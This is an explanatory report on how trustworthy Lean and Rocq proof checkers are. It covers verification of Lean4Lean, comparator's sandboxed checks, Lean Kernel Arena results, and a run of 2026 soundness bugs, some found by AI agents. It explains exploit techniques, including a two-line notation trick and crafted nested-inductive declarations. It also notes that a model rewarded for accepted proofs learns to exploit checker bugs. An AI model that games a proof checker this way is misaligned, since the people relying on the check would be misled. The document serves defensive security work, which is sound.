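Suppose the checker starts in a valid state, and its counter for naming new variables is ahead of every variable in the given term. If `inferLambda` returns a type, then the term and the type both translate into the formal theory, where the translated term has the translated type. The checker also ends in a valid state, and its counter has not decreased.

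The condition on the counter prevents a mistake like the variable-renaming error that worried Harrison. If x₂ reused the name x₁, the checker could fail to distinguish a proof of q from a proof of p. The kernel sometimes calls `inferLambda` on a term already known to be well-typed, and the function then skips the checks on p and q. For this case, the theorem also assumes that the term is well-typed.

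To prove the theorem, Carneiro shows that at every stage the inputs already removed and the rest of the body together make up the original term. He also assumes that the functions `inferLambda` calls are correct. Some of these can call `inferLambda` again, so he has to prove this assumption by induction on the depth of the calls, which works only if the depth is limited.

### Why the checker needs a fuel limit

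MetaRocq could assume that evaluation always ends, but in Lean it doesn't. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand found a counterexample, which Carneiro reproduces in Lean. Let T be the statement "for every statement p, p implies p". A proof of T takes any statement A and a proof of A, and returns a proof of A. The obvious proof of T returns the proof of A it received.

The counterexample is a proof of T called `om`, which works less directly. It starts with `fun z => z (T → T) id z`, a proof of T → T in which `id` is the function that returns its input. Since both A and T → T have proofs, they are equivalent, and Lean has an axiom that equivalent statements are equal. So `om` can convert the proof of T → T into a proof of A. When A is T → T itself, the conversion does nothing and Lean removes it. Evaluation then proceeds as follows:

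```
om (T → T) id om
  = (fun z => z (T → T) id z) om
  = om (T → T) id om
```

This is the expression we started with, so evaluation never ends. Carneiro gives another example in which the same loop affects an equality test about ordinary numbers.

The loop doesn't make Lean inconsistent, and a checker that never finishes doesn't accept anything. But Carneiro needed the checker's functions to always stop so that he could reason about them in Lean, so he added a limit called *fuel*. The checker can make at most 1,000 nested calls to its four central functions, not counting recursion on smaller parts of an expression. If it needs more, it stops with an error. This limit is high enough to check all of Mathlib.

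The fuel limit lets Lean4Lean avoid assuming strong normalization, but Lean4Lean can't be complete the way MetaRocq's checker is. Raising the limit would not make it complete, because Lean's definitional equality is undecidable.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* gives some idea of how much this incompleteness matters in practice. In this public comparison of Lean checkers, a late 2026 version of Lean4Lean rejected all 97 invalid proofs but also 7 of 150 valid ones. One of the seven was a large development called `navier-stokes-euler`, which the official kernel accepts. The published results don't show whether the fuel limit was responsible.

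### Unique typing is still a conjecture

The correctness proof depends on some properties of Lean's theory that nobody has yet proved for Lean4Lean. The most important is *unique typing*, the property that if an expression has both type α and type β, then α and β are definitionally equal.

The checker uses unique typing when it combines equalities. If it finds that e₁ equals e₂ and that e₂ equals e₃, it concludes that e₁ equals e₃ without recording the types, but the formal rule requires both equalities to hold at the same type. If the first holds at type α and the second at type β, then e₂ has both types, and unique typing lets us replace one type with the other.

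Carneiro later found an error in his 2019 thesis's proof of unique typing. The proof arranges typing facts in numbered levels so that facts about typing and equality can depend on each other without circularity. It requires that substituting an expression from level j into one from level i gives a result no higher than the larger of i and j, but the result may be as high as level i + j, so the induction fails.

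Carneiro still believes that unique typing holds. The error doesn't undermine his proof that Lean is consistent relative to set theory, because the thesis also proves that result without using unique typing. But he says that the type checker's correctness proof needs unique typing, and related conjectures, in some form. For now, the proof that the verified functions are correct assumes those conjectures. Nobody had formalized the consistency proof either, according to *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), POPL's announcement of a January talk.

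### A soundness bug found by a failed proof

The unfinished verification has already uncovered a soundness bug in Lean. The function `fun x => c` ignores its input, so the kernel can simplify `(fun x => c) a` to `c` without substituting anything. To recognize such functions quickly, Lean stores a number with each expression that shows how far its unbound variables reach, or zero if it has none.

Lean used a number in a 20-bit field to track the unbound variables in an expression. If the number was too large for the field, Lean printed an error message but continued with the default value of zero. A very deeply nested expression could therefore appear to contain no unbound variables when it had some.

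Carneiro found the problem when he tried and failed to prove that the simplification was correct. He then worked backwards to an exploit that used a similar field for universes. The maximum of 0 and a universe u is u, but nesting this operation about 17 million times makes the expression too deep for the field. Lean then treats the expression as if it contained no variable and can wrongly conclude that universe 0 equals universe 1.

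Universe 0 contains statements, while universe 1 contains ordinary types such as `Bool`, whose values are true and false. If the two universes are equal, `Bool` is a statement, and true and false are both proofs of it. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal, so true equals false, and a proof of False follows.

Ordinary testing would be unlikely to find this bug, because few people would think to try an expression 17 million levels deep. Carneiro points out that soundness bugs tend to occur in situations the developer never considered. A correctness proof has to cover every case, including those.

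Lean's developers changed the code so that an overflow crashes the program. This blocks the exploit, but Lean's definition of the stored number still implies that it is always below 2²⁰, while Carneiro's proof assumes that it is always correct, even for expressions that need a larger number. These contradict each other, and Carneiro acknowledges that his assumption is unsound. A running checker would crash before it reached an expression for which the assumption fails, but Lean's logic doesn't take the crash into account. Since anything can be proved from a contradiction, readers can't rely on machine checking alone and also have to confirm that the proof uses the assumption only where it is harmless.

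### Inductive types and the bug of July 2026

The table separates the parts of Lean's kernel that Carneiro has verified from those that he has only implemented, as of his 2026 paper.

| Part | In the checker? | Correctness proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding types, simplifying and testing equality, with a fixed environment | Yes | Yes, given unique typing and related conjectures |
| Inductive types, including nested ones | Yes | No |
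| Extracting components from structures | Yes | No |
| Adding definitions and theorems to the environment | Yes | No |
| Native evaluation | No | No |

Carneiro considers changes to the environment the most significant unfinished part of the verification, because nobody can use a kernel without its `addDecl` function. The functions he has verified assume that everything already in the environment is valid. If `addDecl` adds an invalid definition, that assumption is false, and the theorems about those functions guarantee nothing.

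He names inductive types as the largest remaining theoretical gap. When a user declares an inductive type, Lean adds the type, the ways to build its values, and a *recursor* for defining functions by recursion on those values. It also adds equations that describe how the recursor computes. Lean therefore needs no guard checker, but its kernel must generate the recursors correctly.

The formal theory handles these equations with a general rule that accepts any equation in the environment. This is safe only if the environment's contents are restricted, since an equation between true and false would make everything provable. Carneiro has not yet specified exactly which equations a valid inductive declaration should add, so there is no specification against which to prove the code for inductive types correct.

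The July 2026 bug was in this code. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the kernel didn't fully check nested inductive types with unused parameters, so a malicious program could make it accept a proof of False. The developers' account, *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, classifies it as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Verification is meant to catch this kind of mistake. A proof about the code would have had to show that every parameter had the right type, and it would probably have failed at the unused ones, as the earlier proof failed at the overflow.

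Reimplementing the feature gave less protection. Lean4Lean follows the C++ kernel so closely that most of the bugs and peculiarities Carneiro found while formalizing it were in both programs. He hopes that verifying his checker will therefore provide strong evidence about the C++ kernel. But where he has copied the method without verifying it, he may also have copied its mistakes. Lean Kernel Arena warns that Lean4Lean isn't truly independent and probably shares some bugs with the C++ kernel. The late 2026 version of Lean4Lean rejects a test called `nested-unused-param`, which seems from its name to target the July bug, but this doesn't show whether earlier versions would have rejected it.

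Newer checkers have had trouble with the same feature. Lean Kernel Arena lists several others written in Lean, including con-leche, ind-models and metalean. These could in principle be proved correct in Lean, but the arena ranks checkers by test performance, so a high rank doesn't mean that anyone has done so. The faster version of metalean wrongly accepted five invalid proofs, and all five test names refer to nesting.

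A filter for AI-written Lean proofs could reduce this risk by rejecting submissions that declare new nested inductive types. Many theorems can be proved without these types, and the filter would lose only the proofs that need them. The code that recognizes nested types would then have to be correct, but it could be much smaller than the code that checks them.

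## Checking the same proof with independent programs

Carneiro has verified only part of a Lean kernel, so the program that accepts OpenAI's Lean proofs does not yet have a correctness proof. A more practical option for sceptics is to export the proof object, which Lean stores, and run it through a checker that different people wrote in a different programming language. Both programs would then have to accept a false theorem for it to go undetected. This gives good protection against bugs that only one program has, but very little against bugs they share.

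### What a second checker receives

The tool lean4export writes a proof to a text file, which contains the theorem, its proof term, and every definition, axiom and earlier theorem that they depend on. Each part of each expression has its own entry, and the entries refer to one another by number. For example, Lean's proof that n + (m + 1) equals (n + m) + 1 takes one line, because the equation follows directly from the definition of addition, but James Hanson counted 572 lines in the exported version, in a discussion that Breitner started (Breitner 2026, *Lean Kernel Arena*). The export of Mathlib has 112.1 million lines and takes up 5.9 gigabytes, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*.

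The format is verbose but simple. A program that reads it needs no tactics, elaborator, or parser for Lean's own language, so one person can write a complete checker. Chris Bailey wrote one called nanoda in Rust. In January 2026 it checked Mathlib almost twice as fast as Lean's own kernel. Bailey said it was faster because it only checks proofs and can therefore use simpler data structures.

External checkers can't check proofs that use native evaluation, because they have no Lean compiler with which to repeat the computation.

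### Lean's ladder of checks

The Lean reference manual describes four checks, each stricter than the one before. How strict a check the user needs depends on whether the proof is "honest" or "malicious". An honest proof may contain mistakes, but its author isn't trying to get around the system. Unreviewed AI-written proofs count as malicious.

| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
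|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem | The imported libraries and all their axioms |
| Listing the axioms | Reveals unfinished proofs and extra axioms anywhere in the theorem's dependencies | The honesty of the libraries' authors |
| lean4checker | Sends the stored proofs through the kernel again | The format of the compiled files, and that no code has changed the statement's meaning or attacked the computer |
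| Comparator | Isolates the submitted code and compares its theorem with a trusted statement | The kernel, comparator itself, the sandbox, and the person who wrote the trusted statement |

The check marks can appear next to a theorem that relies on an unproved lemma. Lean treats `sorry`, its placeholder for a missing proof, as an axiom, so the kernel accepts a proof that cites the lemma. The command `#print axioms` reveals the gap because it lists everything the theorem assumes. However, this command is part of Lean's user interface, not its kernel. *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025) includes in its list of known exploits a bug that made the command report no axioms for a proof that used some.

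The next check, lean4checker, catches theorems that a program added without a proof, but it checks only the theorems in Lean's environment. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) describes a faulty proof from a DeepSeek model. The proof used a common tactic, `apply?`, in a way that triggered a bug, and Lean left the theorem out of the environment without reporting an error. Lean4checker would have missed this because it doesn't confirm that the theorem is present.

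Rute also describes a trick that gets past every check except a comparison with a trusted statement. It needs only two lines:

```
local instance plus : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem strange : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line makes the plus sign mean multiplication for the rest of the file. The theorem therefore means that 1 × 0 = 0, and the kernel correctly accepts it. The proof uses no suspicious axioms, and lean4checker accepts it too. But if a user prints the theorem, Lean displays 1 + 0 = 0.

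### How comparator works

Comparator catches this trick because the user, not the author of the proof, supplies the statement. Lean's *Comparator* and an explanation by its developer, Henrik Böving, describe these steps:

1. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file called the challenge, with `sorry` in place of a proof, and lists the axioms that a solution may use.
2. Comparator builds the submitted file, called the solution, inside a sandbox. Code in the solution can read the computer's files but can write almost nowhere except the project's build folder.
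3. In a separate sandbox, lean4export turns the compiled solution into text. Comparator treats the challenge in the same way.
4. Comparator confirms that the theorem is the same in both exports, along with every definition that its statement uses, directly or indirectly.
5. It rejects the solution if the proof depends on an axiom that isn't on the list.
6. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel. If the user has turned on nanoda, comparator gives nanoda the same export, and both programs must accept it.

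With the two-line trick, comparator rejects the solution at step 4 because the plus sign stands for addition in the challenge and multiplication in the solution. Because the comparison is literal, comparator also rejects a legitimate solution that has the theorem in a different but definitionally equal form.

Steps 2 and 3 protect comparator from the files it checks. A compiled Lean file consists largely of memory addresses, which Lean follows without checking. If a checker loads a malicious file directly, the file might take control of the checker and make it print "accept". Comparator never loads the solution's compiled file. An attacker who took over lean4export could still only send comparator different text, which would have to pass the remaining steps.

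SafeVerify, an earlier and lighter tool, also compares a solution with a reference file and checks its axioms, but it works on compiled files. In January 2026, Rute noted that Hanson had recently found attacks that worked on SafeVerify but not on comparator. Isolation helped again in July, when Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that a hostile program could exploit only by running in the same process as the kernel. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the bug didn't affect comparator users.

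Other kernel bugs still affect the check after the proof is exported, and isolation does not help against them. The release notes in The Lean Language Reference mention several that affect comparator unless the user also runs a checker such as nanoda. An early version of the manual described comparator with the official kernel alone. A newer edition recommends turning on external checkers and adds "unaligned AI" to the situations that call for this level of care. With nanoda on, comparator needs only one of the two kernels to be correct.

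Comparator also assumes that the user hasn't compiled the solution before. Compiling a Lean file can run any code its author put in it, and that code could have altered the challenge. Someone who has spent weeks developing a proof with an AI system has probably compiled it many times, so they should write the challenge and run comparator on a clean machine.

Some challenges require a definition as well as a proof, and comparator can't check whether the definition is a sensible answer. Its documentation gives the example of a challenge to define a statement S and prove that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when S does. The user wants S to be "true" or "false", which would settle the hypothesis. A solver can instead define S as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator would accept this, so a person or another program has to check the definition.

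In October 2025 Böving needed about 20 seconds on one processor core to check a proof related to an Erdős problem. That is fine for a final check but too slow for many developers who train AI systems with reinforcement learning, because their expensive processors would sit idle waiting for each batch of results. Several people asked Böving for a faster mode that would trust Mathlib without rechecking it. He was reluctant, because people would no longer know exactly what it meant for a proof to pass. Rute agreed that the official tool should be strict but warned that developers would then train on weaker checks, and their models would learn to exploit the weaknesses. Developers can address both concerns by training with a fast check and using comparator before they publish anything.

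### The Lean Kernel Arena

Joachim Breitner launched the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026 to test checkers on exported proofs. By February it had five checkers, including the official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean. Breitner reported that writing the tests had already uncovered problems in nanoda and Lean4Lean.

By late November, Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 checkers, some of them variants of the same program. Some were written in unlikely languages, such as COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. The arena ran the checkers on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones, and 30 corner cases with no agreed answer. It ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject. The table shows some of the results, with times estimated from the number of instructions each program executed.

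| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Time to check Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | 0 | 0 | 33.7 minutes |
| nanoda | Rust | 0 | 0 (declined 2) | 16.0 minutes |
| nano-lean | Rust | 0 | 0 | 63 seconds |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | 0 | 7 | 40.3 minutes |
| nanoclo-fortran | Fortran | 6 | 0 (declined or crashed on 2) | crashed |

Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof. Speed was a poor guide to soundness. The Python checker rpylean checked Mathlib in only 96 seconds but accepted four invalid proofs. These results come from a round still in progress. Lean Kernel Arena's *Rounds* warns against comparing figures from different rounds, because the checkers, the tests and Lean all change.

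A filter that requires unanimous approval loses every proof that any one of its checkers fails to handle. The results suggest that adding nanoda to a filter would hold back very few valid proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* shows that the two it declined are tiny files that test unusual numbering in the export format. Adding Lean4Lean would hold back more valid proofs.

### What passing the tests shows

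If a checker rejects all 97 invalid proofs, its author has avoided 97 particular mistakes, many of which other authors have made. Running the proofs again after a later change to the checker will probably reveal any of these mistakes that the change introduces.

The tests are much weaker evidence about mistakes that nobody has thought of, because people wrote them around errors they already had in mind. Developers can also download the tests and fix their checkers until everything passes. Even if the 97 proofs were a random sample of all the bad proofs that a filter might receive, a checker that wrongly accepted 3% of bad proofs would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 97 tests. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 tests. Breitner knows that the collection has gaps. He wrote a deliberately simple checker and promised a drink to anyone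 who found a hole in it, since each hole would reveal a missing test.

In February 2026, Breitner wrote that the official Lean kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean were all serious implementations and that each had passed every test at some point, though not all three at the same time. But by the end of July, people had found soundness bugs in the official kernel and a bug in nanoda that a false proof could exploit.

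### Do separately written checkers fail separately?

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts a given bad proof with probability 1 in 1,000. The probability that both accept it is the probability that the first does, multiplied by the probability that the second does *when the first already has*. If the checkers fail independently, the second number is also 1 in 1,000, and the result is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

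Now suppose that the second checker shares a fifth of the first one's faults, so that it also accepts a fifth of the bad proofs that the first accepts. Then the result is

1/1,000 × 1/5 = 1/5,000.

This is 200 times higher, almost entirely because of the shared faults, so removing every other fault from the second checker would hardly change the figure. Adding a third checker with the shared faults wouldn't help either. A user therefore needs to know how much the checkers' faults overlap before relying on several of them.

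Engineers had proposed running several versions of critical software side by side, hoping that programmers who worked separately would make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had students at two universities write 27 programs from the same specification, for a simplified missile-defence problem, and ran every program on a million random inputs. The programs were individually good, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than would be expected if their failures were independent. Some programmers had made equivalent errors in the same difficult parts of the problem.

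The experiment used students and only one problem, so we can't use it to estimate what fraction of faults two proof checkers share. But it does show that people working separately can make the same mistakes. The arena's results also suggest this. Six entries, which seem from their names to belong to four projects, accept the same invalid proof, `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`. Each of the six accepts only two to six of the 97 invalid proofs, so this overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. The test's name suggests that it concerns nested inductive types, one of the most complicated features of Lean's kernel.

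Lean checkers may also share faults for a reason that didn't apply to Knight and Leveson's programs. The students worked from a written specification, but Breitner said in February that the specification for Lean checkers was unclear and might simply be whatever the official kernel does. When the arena opened, nanoda accepted declarations that were labelled as theorems but whose types weren't statements, and the official kernel rejected them. Nobody could use this to prove False, but Breitner preferred the checkers to agree, and Bailey added the missing check within half an hour. That change was harmless, but if developers settle disagreements by copying the official kernel, they may copy its mistakes too.

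Lean Kernel Arena doesn't count Lean4Lean as truly independent. nanoda is more independent, and it gives a different answer from the official kernel on 5 of the 30 corner cases. None of these differences is known to affect soundness. Disagreements are still useful because they can expose a bug that neither program would reveal alone, which slides from Lean (2026) present as the main argument for having many kernels. Agreement is less informative, because two checkers with the same fault also agree.

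### Why an adversary changes the calculation

The figures of 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 5,000 apply to a bad proof that somebody happens to submit, such as one with an accidental mistake. An adversary looks for a bad proof that both checkers accept and submits only that one. However rare such proofs are, a single accepted proof of False is enough, because any statement can be proved from it.

An adversary can also practise, because the official kernel and nanoda are public and anyone can run them privately as often as they like. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 1,000,000 chance of getting past both, a million attempts would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. A skilled attacker would do better by reading the code and targeting its weak points. An AI system can search this way even if nobody intends it to. As a contributor to Rute's discussion of the DeepSeek proof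 observed, a model that earns a reward for every accepted proof will keep using any bug it finds in the checker.

An adversary can also fool two checkers that share no fault, because a single proof can contain one part designed to fool the first checker and another designed to fool the second. This contradicts the assumption in the calculation above that an unshared fault in one checker is almost harmless because the other checker will catch the bad proof. The Lean Language Reference reports that in July 2026 Ramana Kumar wrote a proof that got past both the official kernel and nanoda by exploiting unrelated bugs.

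A second checker still makes an attack harder. The adversary has to find a bug in each program and exploit both in one file, and the attack fails as soon as developers fix either bug. Anyone who keeps the exported proofs can also check them all again whenever someone fixes a checker or writes a new one. The adversary has to commit to a proof before seeing those future checkers.

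## Deliberate searches for accepted proofs of false statements

If a checker accepts a proof of False, that version of the checker is unsound, and anyone can confirm this by running the checker on the proof, no matter who found it or how. For decades, people found such proofs mostly while working on the checkers. In 2026 AI systems began to search for them, and within months they had found several in both Rocq and Lean.

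### Rocq's list of critical bugs

Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs in stable releases since version 8.0, which came out in 2004. The copy of Coq's *critical-bugs.md* that shipped with version 8.20 in 2024 has 56 entries, or nearly three a year. The developers had fixed 49 of these bugs and left six open, and they thought the remaining one probably couldn't lead to a false theorem. In 2020, the MetaRocq team estimated about one critical bug a year for the kernel alone, whereas the list also covers the standard library, a separate checker called coqchk, and `Print Assumptions`, the command that shows which axioms a theorem rests on.

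| Component | Fixed bugs |
|---|---|
| Evaluators that test whether expressions are equal | 19 |
| Universes | 7 |
| Basic typing rules, including the guard checker | 6 |
| Axioms and specifications in the libraries | 6 |
| Modules | 5 |
| Extracting components from records | 3 |
| Other | 3 |

The largest group, of 19 bugs, supports the earlier worry about adding features to make a kernel faster. Rocq has an ordinary evaluator and two fast ones, which compile expressions before running them. In one of the bugs, the translation to OCaml could give two Rocq names the same OCaml name, so the evaluator could confuse True with False. Coqchk has neither fast evaluator, and the Coq project lists 16 of the 19 bugs as not affecting it. Someone who checked proofs with coqchk would therefore have avoided most of these bugs, though proofs that need heavy computation would take longer to check.

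Some bugs lasted for many years. In May 2006, a weakness entered the code that lets a single inductive type serve several universes. The developers fixed it in August 2019 and fixed another variant that November.

For many entries, the list rates how likely somebody is to trigger the bug by accident. That rating is useful for mathematicians checking their own work, but it is the wrong measure for a filter that receives AI-written proofs. For example, one of the six open bugs has the risk rating "none" because exploiting it requires a specially crafted file, which an adversary would be willing to make.

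Another open bug makes `Print Assumptions` misleading. If a module proves False with one of Rocq's checks switched off, `Print Assumptions` may still report that a theorem relying on that module has no unusual assumptions. VulnCheck, a company that catalogues software vulnerabilities, notes that coqchk rejects the resulting file.

### Stérin's search with AI agents

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin used AI agents to search for proofs of False in Rocq and in three checkers for Lean. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and ran for about 72 hours, with hints from experts about where to look.

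| Checker | Proofs of False found |
|---|---|
| Rocq | 7 |
| nanoda | 2 |
| Lean4Lean | 1 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0 |

VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* credits Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with finding a fault in the guard checker, Rocq's safeguard against recursion that never ends. The checker did not follow some calls that a function makes indirectly, through its own arguments. VulnCheck describes a similar fault in how the checker handled several functions defined together. It looked for calls from a function to itself but overlooked calls from one function to another. That fault entered the code in version 8.20, and `Print Assumptions` did not reveal it. Rocq 9.2.0, released in the same month as Stérin's experiment, fixed both faults.

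The guard checker was a promising place to look. The Rocq Prover's release notes list at least three inconsistencies there that the developers had fixed in version 9.1, in September 2025. MetaRocq's correctness proof assumes that the guard checker works, so MetaRocq gave no protection against these faults.

Lean's official kernel did much better than Rocq in the table, but Stérin warned that the hints for Rocq were more precise, which gave the agents a better start there, so the table isn't a reliable ranking. The same agents found faults in two other Lean checkers, which suggests that the official kernel had few faults that agents of this ability could find easily with the hints they had. People did find several faults in it that summer.

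### Lean's kernel in July 2026

Hanson (2026) had already attacked Lean in January, in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*. He used unsafe code to give the kernel a malformed number, about which its arithmetic gave contradictory answers, and derived Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction. This was one of the attacks that worked on SafeVerify but not on comparator.

On July 22, Lean's developers released a fix for another soundness bug, issue #14484. Lean (2026) credits the discovery to Patrick Hulin, who used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The kernel must reject any definition whose value contains a variable that nothing in the expression introduces. It checked ordinary definitions and theorems for such variables, but before the fix it didn't check *opaque* definitions, whose values later proofs can't use. This was the bug that comparator's isolation blocked. A hostile program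 could exploit it only from inside the kernel's own process, where, according to Lean (2026), the program would already have had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

Three days later Ramana Kumar, one of the researchers behind Candle, published a more serious case, a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

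On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported it as issue #14576. The fault was in how the kernel translates nested inductive types into simpler auxiliary types. When a new type appears inside an existing one, the existing type may have a parameter that its values never use. The translation dropped such parameters, so the kernel never checked the arguments supplied for them and could miss one that broke the typing rules. The repair makes the kernel check these arguments too.

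Lean's elaborator does check them, so an ordinary declaration couldn't trigger the bug. An attacker had to write a program that sent the declaration straight to the kernel. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026) notes that such a program could run when somebody builds a project or imports a malicious library. Comparator's sandbox didn't stop the attack, because the bad declaration went into the exported proof like any other, and the official kernel, which is the default check, then accepted it.

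Nanoda checked the argument that the official kernel skipped, but the older version of nanoda had a different bug. An expression that extracts a component from a structure also names the structure's type, and that version didn't check that the name was right. Kumar's file put an expression with the wrong type name in the argument that the official kernel skipped, so both checkers accepted the file.

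Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report. According to the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who runs the Lean Kernel Arena, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become strong enough to find the Lean bug. If the model did use the report, AI systems can learn from a published fix how to attack anyone who hasn't upgraded. The postmortem advises people who rely on a second checker to keep both up to date.

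Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and a new release came out the same day. The postmortem confirms that Lean4Lean had the bug too, because Carneiro had ported its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel.

### Further faults in August and September

The July bugs prompted a closer look at the rest of the kernel. In its notes for version 4.33.0, released on August 10, Lean (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel and related code. Five fix definite soundness bugs, including the two from July, and most of the others add precautionary checks. Two of these five bugs could get past comparator unless the user had turned on an external checker. One was #14576, and in the other, the kernel failed to recognize some expressions that could stand for the universe of statements.

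Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False. The fixes appeared on August 21.

| Fault | Repair | Did nanoda have the same fault? |
|---|---|---|
| The result of an equality test could depend on which tests came before it | Store the result for each pair of expressions separately | No, it caught both known exploits |
| A test for whether an expression is a statement answered "no" when it should have rejected the expression | Reject the expression | Yes |
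| A counter that tracks the use of an object in memory could overflow | Stop counting at the limit and keep the object | No |

The first fault arose even though the equality test was sound. As Lean (2026) explains, the test can miss equalities. It might find that a equals b and that b equals c, but fail to find that a equals c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, so it would accept that a equals c only if it had already compared the other two pairs. A crafted input exploited this change in the result to make a type's recursor inconsistent with its computation rule. An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits.

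The second fault is more troubling for anyone who relies on independent checkers. In July, the postmortem could reasonably say that a second kernel was still useful, since an attacker had needed two separate bugs. This time the same mistake led both the official kernel and nanoda to accept the same bogus proof, and upgrading nanoda wouldn't have helped. Lean says that Lean4Lean probably didn't have the bug, even though it is less independent than nanoda. The official kernel also contained a second copy of the faulty test, which had to be repaired separately.

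The third fault was an overflow in Lean's runtime system rather than in the kernel's logic. An attacker could use it to corrupt memory on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes free. Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were safe, which is a good reason to have at least one checker in another language. The same release stopped using old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in them could produce wrong results in rare cases.

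Lean (2026) says that all three exploits needed a deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources. The developers also made the kernel check each recursor it generates, which it previously accepted without checking. This check would have caught the first fault at a later stage.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, parodying Anthropic's recent formalization of the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Its researchers had found the bug behind the proof while using GPT-5.6 to review code. According to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the bug was in a function that extracts part of a text. When the requested position was extremely large, the function's logical definition gave an empty result, but the compiled code returned the whole text. A proof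 could establish the first answer by ordinary evaluation and the second by native evaluation, which is a contradiction.

The kernel worked as designed, and Lean's editor showed blue check marks next to the theorem. But the proof's axiom list included an extra one for native evaluation, so a filter that allows only the standard axioms would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory problem about three hours after the report, and the two versions of the function agreed five days later.

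People also kept finding faults in Rocq. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* describes another fault in the guard checker, which relied on information about a type that an earlier step could have changed. It credits Brossard and Yann Leray, who had written several of the previous repairs. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026), published in August, concerns a setting that turns off universe checks inside one module. When the module ended, Rocq restored the main setting but left a second copy unchanged. Red Hat's *Bug 2523147* (2026) shows that the Linux distribution Fedora closed this issue on October 6 with packages of Rocq 9.3.0.

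### How to read a bug record

A proof of False shows that one version of a checker can accept a false statement, but not that the theorems people had already checked with that version are false. Most of the exploits above require something that no honest author would write. If the repaired checker still accepts a stored proof, that proof didn't depend on the bug.

Comparing checkers by counting their bugs is also hard. Rocq is older than Lean and has a more complicated kernel, but people have also searched it more thoroughly and kept a careful record. Gaëtan Gilbert, one of Rocq's release managers, found or helped to find at least 13 of the 56 bugs on its list. If he had worked on something else, the list would probably be shorter and Rocq would be less sound. Similarly, several people had just begun to examine Lean's kernel with strong AI models when the cluster of bugs appeared in the summer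 of 2026, so the cluster is no sign that the kernel had got worse. Paulson, who develops Isabelle, did not claim that his own system was safer. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and that somebody might find "a new and monstrous bug" tomorrow.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the checker has an exploitable bug, and let p be the probability that the search would find such a bug if there is one. If the search fails, the probability that the checker has a bug falls to

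π(1 − p) / (1 − πp).

Suppose π is 50%. If the search had a 90% chance of finding an existing bug, finding none reduces the probability that one exists to about 9%. If it had only a 10% chance, the probability is still about 47%. So a report that agents searched for 72 hours and found no bug doesn't usefully limit the risk unless we can also estimate p.

Stérin's experiment shows how far off a guess about p could be. Lutra Security lists every version of Lean before 4.32.2 as affected by #14576. If that is right, the bug was already in the official kernel when Stérin's agents searched it in March, and they missed it. Kumar exploited it in AI-assisted work four months later.

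One way to estimate p is to plant bugs in a copy of the checker and count how many the agents find. Researchers could also use an old version whose bugs are now known, but the models' training data may describe those bugs. Planted bugs avoid this problem, though they may be easier to find than the real ones that remain. It would also help to know which parts of the kernel the agents examined, since a thorough search of the equality test provides little evidence about bugs in the handling of inductive types. Even a good estimate would apply only to a search of similar size by similar models, and a company that trains a model against a checker may make far more attempts than any test did, with a newer model.

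The Lean maintainers' postmortem describes #14576 as an implementation mistake, not a flaw in Lean's theory, and they fixed it within hours. The theory never allowed the badly typed expression that the kernel failed to reject, so the bug gives no reason to doubt Lean's axioms or Carneiro's argument that they are consistent.

This reply doesn't cover every bug in every proof assistant. Rocq's list includes a library whose axiom, that equivalent statements are equal, contradicted the rules for recursive functions. The library had been inconsistent from the beginning without anybody knowing, and in 2014 the developers had to change those rules. The reply also doesn't settle whether a system has report soundness, which depends on the program people actually run. A user who received the Collatz "disproof" from a filter would have had a false report, however good the theory was.

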